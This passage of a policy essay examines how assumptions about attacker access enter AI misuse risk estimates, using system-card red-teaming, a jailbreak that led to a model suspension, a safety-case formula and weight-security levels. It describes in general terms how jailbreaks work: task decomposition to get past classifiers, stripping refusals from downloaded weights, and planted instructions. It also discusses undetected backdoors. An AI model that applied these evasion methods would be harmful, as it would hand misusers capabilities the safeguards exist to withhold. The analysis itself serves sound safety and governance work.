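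Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it has found, not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. A programming agent produces a long record of commands and files, so part of the 80% share for Claude Code may reflect how easy those accounts were to analyse. Planted attacks may be underrepresented for a similar reason. Anthropic could follow the group that stole the AI vendor's keys partly because the group also used Claude. An attacker who wrote injections by hand would not have appeared in Anthropic's records.

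Successful backdoors may be the hardest attacks to count, because even after someone triggers one, the model's owner may mistake the result for an ordinary error. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has planted one. It is somewhat better evidence against frequent, obvious sabotage, which users would probably notice.

Attackers also have little reason to use a difficult method while an easy one works. The misuse in Anthropic's September report, apart from the distillation case, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, while Fable and Mythos have stronger safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards may have stopped attackers, or the less protected models may have been good enough. Similarly, the remark that "real attackers don't compute gradients" may describe what attackers needed at the time rather than what they could do. If developers make stolen accounts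 and simple rewording less effective, more attackers may turn to downloaded models or automated searches, and past incidents will then be a poor guide to their methods.

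## How access assumptions enter company and government risk estimates

A model that nobody has used yet has no incident records, so companies and governments have to rely on tests before a release. Someone has to decide which attackers the test results apply to.

### From capability test to release

Leading developers usually measure what a model can do without its safeguards, test how hard the safeguards are to get past, and then judge how much risk remains. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also bases the tests on the access attackers are expected to have, so testers should fine-tune a model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability tests as an early warning. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the company must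 approve a safety case before general release. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1, the public model, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. It gives enough detail to follow the hacking results through all three steps.

| Step | What the attacker is assumed to have | Result |
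|---|---|---|
| Measure capability | Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off | Working attacks on Firefox in 245 of 250 trials (98%) |
| Test the safeguards | Fable 5.1 through prompts, with thousands of tries | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Judge the remaining risk | Mostly an ordinary account | A judgement, not a measurement |

The 98% figure depends on access that most attackers lack. The testers gave the unrestricted model crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had fixed in the next version. They also ran the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. Anthropic doesn't present the figure as a forecast of what the public could do. It tests the unrestricted model because the underlying capability matters most to its risk assessment and because some vetted users get that access. That group may be growing.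 In September, Anthropic had not yet added Mythos 5.1 to its programme for vetted security users, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through an expanded version of the programme.

When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a hacking request, the user usually gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers fired consistently in every hacking capability test, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8. This argument covers people who ask openly, but Anthropic relies on red-teaming for people who disguise their requests.

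Trajectory Labs, an outside team, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, but only after a second, weaker model had supplied crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. Giving the same testers the same tasks with only the weaker model would test this, but the system card includes no such comparison.

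The choice of interface also changes the results for ordinary harmful requests. Through the API with no system prompt, 5.3% of Fable 5.1's responses to such requests were not harmless by Anthropic's deliberately strict standard, compared with 0.5% on claude.ai. Of the four models Anthropic tested both ways, Fable 5.1 did worst through the API and almost tied for best on claude.ai. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so neither figure describes the complete product.

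No published formula connects these figures to the decision to release. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two hacking risk tiers, but added safeguards because the model had done so well in the tests. Anthropic doesn't attribute the added safeguards to any single score.

The biology decisions are just as hard to trace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it.

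A risk estimate also depends on whose use of the model the safeguards cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models to produce training data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even attackers with basic technical training. The totals don't show whether anyone sought dangerous help. Red-teaming the public product could not have revealed the gap, because the contractors reached the models through separate platforms.

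### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a government decision followed directly from a test. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found a way of prompting it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon shared the finding with administration officials on 11 June and at least five other companies also contacted the administration. The next day, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

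One working jailbreak was enough to prompt the order, which neither Axios nor Anthropic links to an attack success rate. Attackers needed only the ability to prompt the public model, so the dispute was about how much the jailbreak gave them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. The official apparently reasoned from what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely, while Anthropic reasoned from what this jailbreak had unlocked.

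The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Anthropic had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It argues that Amazon's technique got requests of this kind through but did not unlock dangerous capabilities. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed it as isolated.

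The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure applies to an attacker who repeats a known method, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against fixed attacks. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's assessment can't explain why the government changed its policy, because it applied equally to the version the government had restricted. No public account shows that the government lifted the controls because of the 99% figure either.

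Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the government let US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure resume using Mythos 5, the less protected model, before it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Officials evidently considered who would use the model as well as what it could do.

### Turning red-team time into an estimate of harm

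Most of these judgements do not include an estimate of how the difficulty of a jailbreak affects the harm it would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate this. The hypothetical attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with help from a hosted AI assistant.

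A paid red team tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. The developer then uses a calculation with seven inputs to estimate how much this delay would reduce attackers' chances of success.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from | If attackers have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Experts | May rise if the weights are public |
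| D | Damage per successful attempt | Experts | No direct change |
| T | Time an attacker invests | Experts | No direct change |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Experts | No change |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | May rise if attackers train the model further |
| Q | Harmful requests per day with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests | Probably little change |
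| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | The red team | Falls to roughly the time needed to remove refusals |

The added risk is the expected harm with the protected assistant minus the expected harm with none:

added risk = a × D × (average of p_post(T) − average of p_none(T))

where p_post is the chance of success with the protected assistant, and the averages are over the different amounts of time that attackers invest. (The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre, apparently a misprint for p_none.) The red team's result enters through one equation:

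p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who has received r answers has made as much progress as someone who got those answers from an unprotected assistant, but has also spent E(r) getting past the safeguards.

To take invented numbers, suppose 40 novices a year each invest 100 days and would make ten requests a day. Their chance of success is 1% with no AI, 2% after 50 days with an unprotected assistant and 5% after 100 days. If evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work, 100 days of effort achieves what 50 would have achieved without safeguards. The assistant then adds

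40 × (2% − 1%) = 0.4 successful attempts a year

compared with 1.6 if it had no safeguards.

Now suppose the attackers have the weights and can remove the refusals in two days. They have 98 days left, which gives them a success rate of about 4.9%, and the added risk becomes

40 × (4.9% − 1%) ≈ 1.6 successful attempts a year

The red team's result was accurate for people who could only prompt the model, but relying on it here would understate the added risk by a factor of four. E(r) has to change when attackers have more access than the red team had. Other inputs may change too, since public weights could attract more attackers, and some of them could train the model to be more capable.

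Clymer and colleagues guard against smaller differences by giving the red team at least as many resources as a novice, including information about the safeguards. They measure the effect of account bans separately. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. The red team can't legally try everything, so experts adjust this time penalty to account for illegal methods. Stolen API keys would enter the estimate through the experts' adjustment.

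Published jailbreaks reduce E(r) as well, since copying one takes almost no time. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release and testers to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. They simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit. Their hypothetical developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

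Neither remedy works on weights that people have already downloaded. Clymer and colleagues limit their case to hosted assistants, and leave aside the argument that open-weight models might offset their dangers by making society more resilient. They also describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The calculation may be most useful for showing which assumption a risk estimate depends on most.

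### How likely attackers are to get the weights

For a hosted model, the safety case assumes that outsiders are unlikely to remove safeguards, because nobody outside the developer seems both motivated and able to do so. Theft of the weights is one way that assumption could fail. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, covers theft in more detail and defines five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop.

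| Security level | Strongest attacker it should probably stop | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | A leading state cyber agency on a standard operation | Up to $10 million and a year |
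| 5 | A leading state on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion and several years |

Google DeepMind's framework uses these levels. Its 2025 versions recommend level 2 for a model that could give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, and level 4 for one that could automate AI research. Meeting level 2 does not imply that a company can keep out a criminal syndicate with a million dollars.

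A security level describes which attackers should fail. It doesn't give the chance that someone will succeed this year, which also depends on who tries. An analyst needs that chance to include theft in a risk estimate. In the invented example, a 1% yearly chance that somebody steals and publishes the weights would contribute

1% × 1.6 = 0.016 expected successes

or about 4% of the total. But if publication raised the number of attempts from 40 to 400, there would be about 19 more successes than with no AI at all. The same 1% chance would then contribute 0.19, roughly a third of the total. The estimate is therefore sensitive both to the chance of theft and to what the thief does next. A state that keeps the weights to itself would create a different risk from a hacker who posts them online.

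### What official documents require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most specific of the main policy texts on access. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree that their evaluators will be at least as able as relevant misusers to draw out a model's capabilities. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Fine-tuning tests are therefore necessary for an open-weight model, but could be lighter for a model that customers can only use through a chat window.

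The Code also calls for independent evaluators to be able to study the most capable version of a model, including one with the fewest safeguards where it exists. Each company must name the kinds of attacker it intends to stop from stealing the weights, including outside groups and insiders, but the Code doesn't impose a particular RAND security level. It waives the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

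The Code combines worst-case and probability-weighted thinking. Testers have to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, but the company's analysis should also consider how many malicious actors there might be, how capable they are and what motivates them. Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave companies considerable freedom to decide how much testing is enough.

US guidance is less demanding. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how before they measure the risk. The guide is voluntary, and its second draft appeared in January 2025. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to expand government evaluators' early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so that the evaluators could test both before release. This is one company's commitment and does not give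 evaluators a general right of access.

Government tests of Chinese open-weight models show why it matters whether a model's weights are public. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. It also found that agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The finding about planted instructions is useful to any company that builds an assistant on the model. The jailbreaking result is less informative about a determined criminal, who can train away the refusals. That hardly matters for R1-0528, which had few refusals left to remove, but a score of 8% for an open-weight model could have been badly misleading because an attacker could remove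 the refusals behind it.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is a clearer case of testing with weaker attacks than the release allows, because it used only single prompts on open-weight models. Maple and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they also write that jailbreak benchmarks support decisions about deployment, risk management and governance. An official who used the benchmark's 18.65% unsafe-response rate to judge an open release would be considering an attacker with less access than the release gives. There appears to be no public decision based on that figure.

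The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release don't reliably predict how systems behave in use, and notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove. The report informs governments but sets no standard for how much access testers should assume attackers have.

A vague standard can also make an inadequate defence look adequate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* examines defences against distillation, the copying of a closed model through its answers. Whether a defence counts as effective depends on how many queries the attacker can make, what data they already have and what the interface lets them see or control. The paper warns that a company could cite such a defence as evidence of regulatory compliance without specifying any of these conditions, giving regulators a false sense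 of security.

### Worst-case and probability-weighted policy

The argument for worst-case estimates is strongest when a decision can't be reversed. A company that publishes weights can't recall them when someone discovers a better attack, so it has to consider future attackers as well as current ones. Weighted estimates also depend on how many attackers have each kind of access, and incident records are too incomplete to provide those numbers. A company under pressure to release a model could choose low ones, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. If a single successful attack could kill thousands of people, the risk remains serious even when the average success rate is low.

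However, a policy based only on the worst case treats a model that one state agency might steal much like a model that anyone can download. It also ignores the drawbacks of restrictions. The Fable 5 suspension took the model away from defenders as well as attackers, and the new classifier then flagged harmless coding requests more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Clymer and colleagues make a related objection to their own method, that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit.

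Weighting also helps estimate how much risk a release adds. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking one model prevents less harm than you would expect from its test scores. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, approves of Anthropic's decision to estimate both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk, given that other developers' models exist. A regulator needs both estimates because small additions to risk can add up.

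Anthropic's proposed system for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is a partial form of weighting. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could find the technique. Anthropic hopes these categories will give developers and governments common terms for the risk. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. But the scores don't include the number of people who want to cause harm, so developers and governments can use them to rank jailbreaks but not to estimate how much damage to expect.

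Much of the disagreement is about whether there will be time to correct a mistake. The developer of a hosted model can start from a weighted estimate, watch for new jailbreaks and restrict access if the estimate proves too low. This works only if the developer can respond before the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues concede that taking a month to respond is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Even the developer of a hosted model has to plan for such a threat as though attackers already had the jailbreak.
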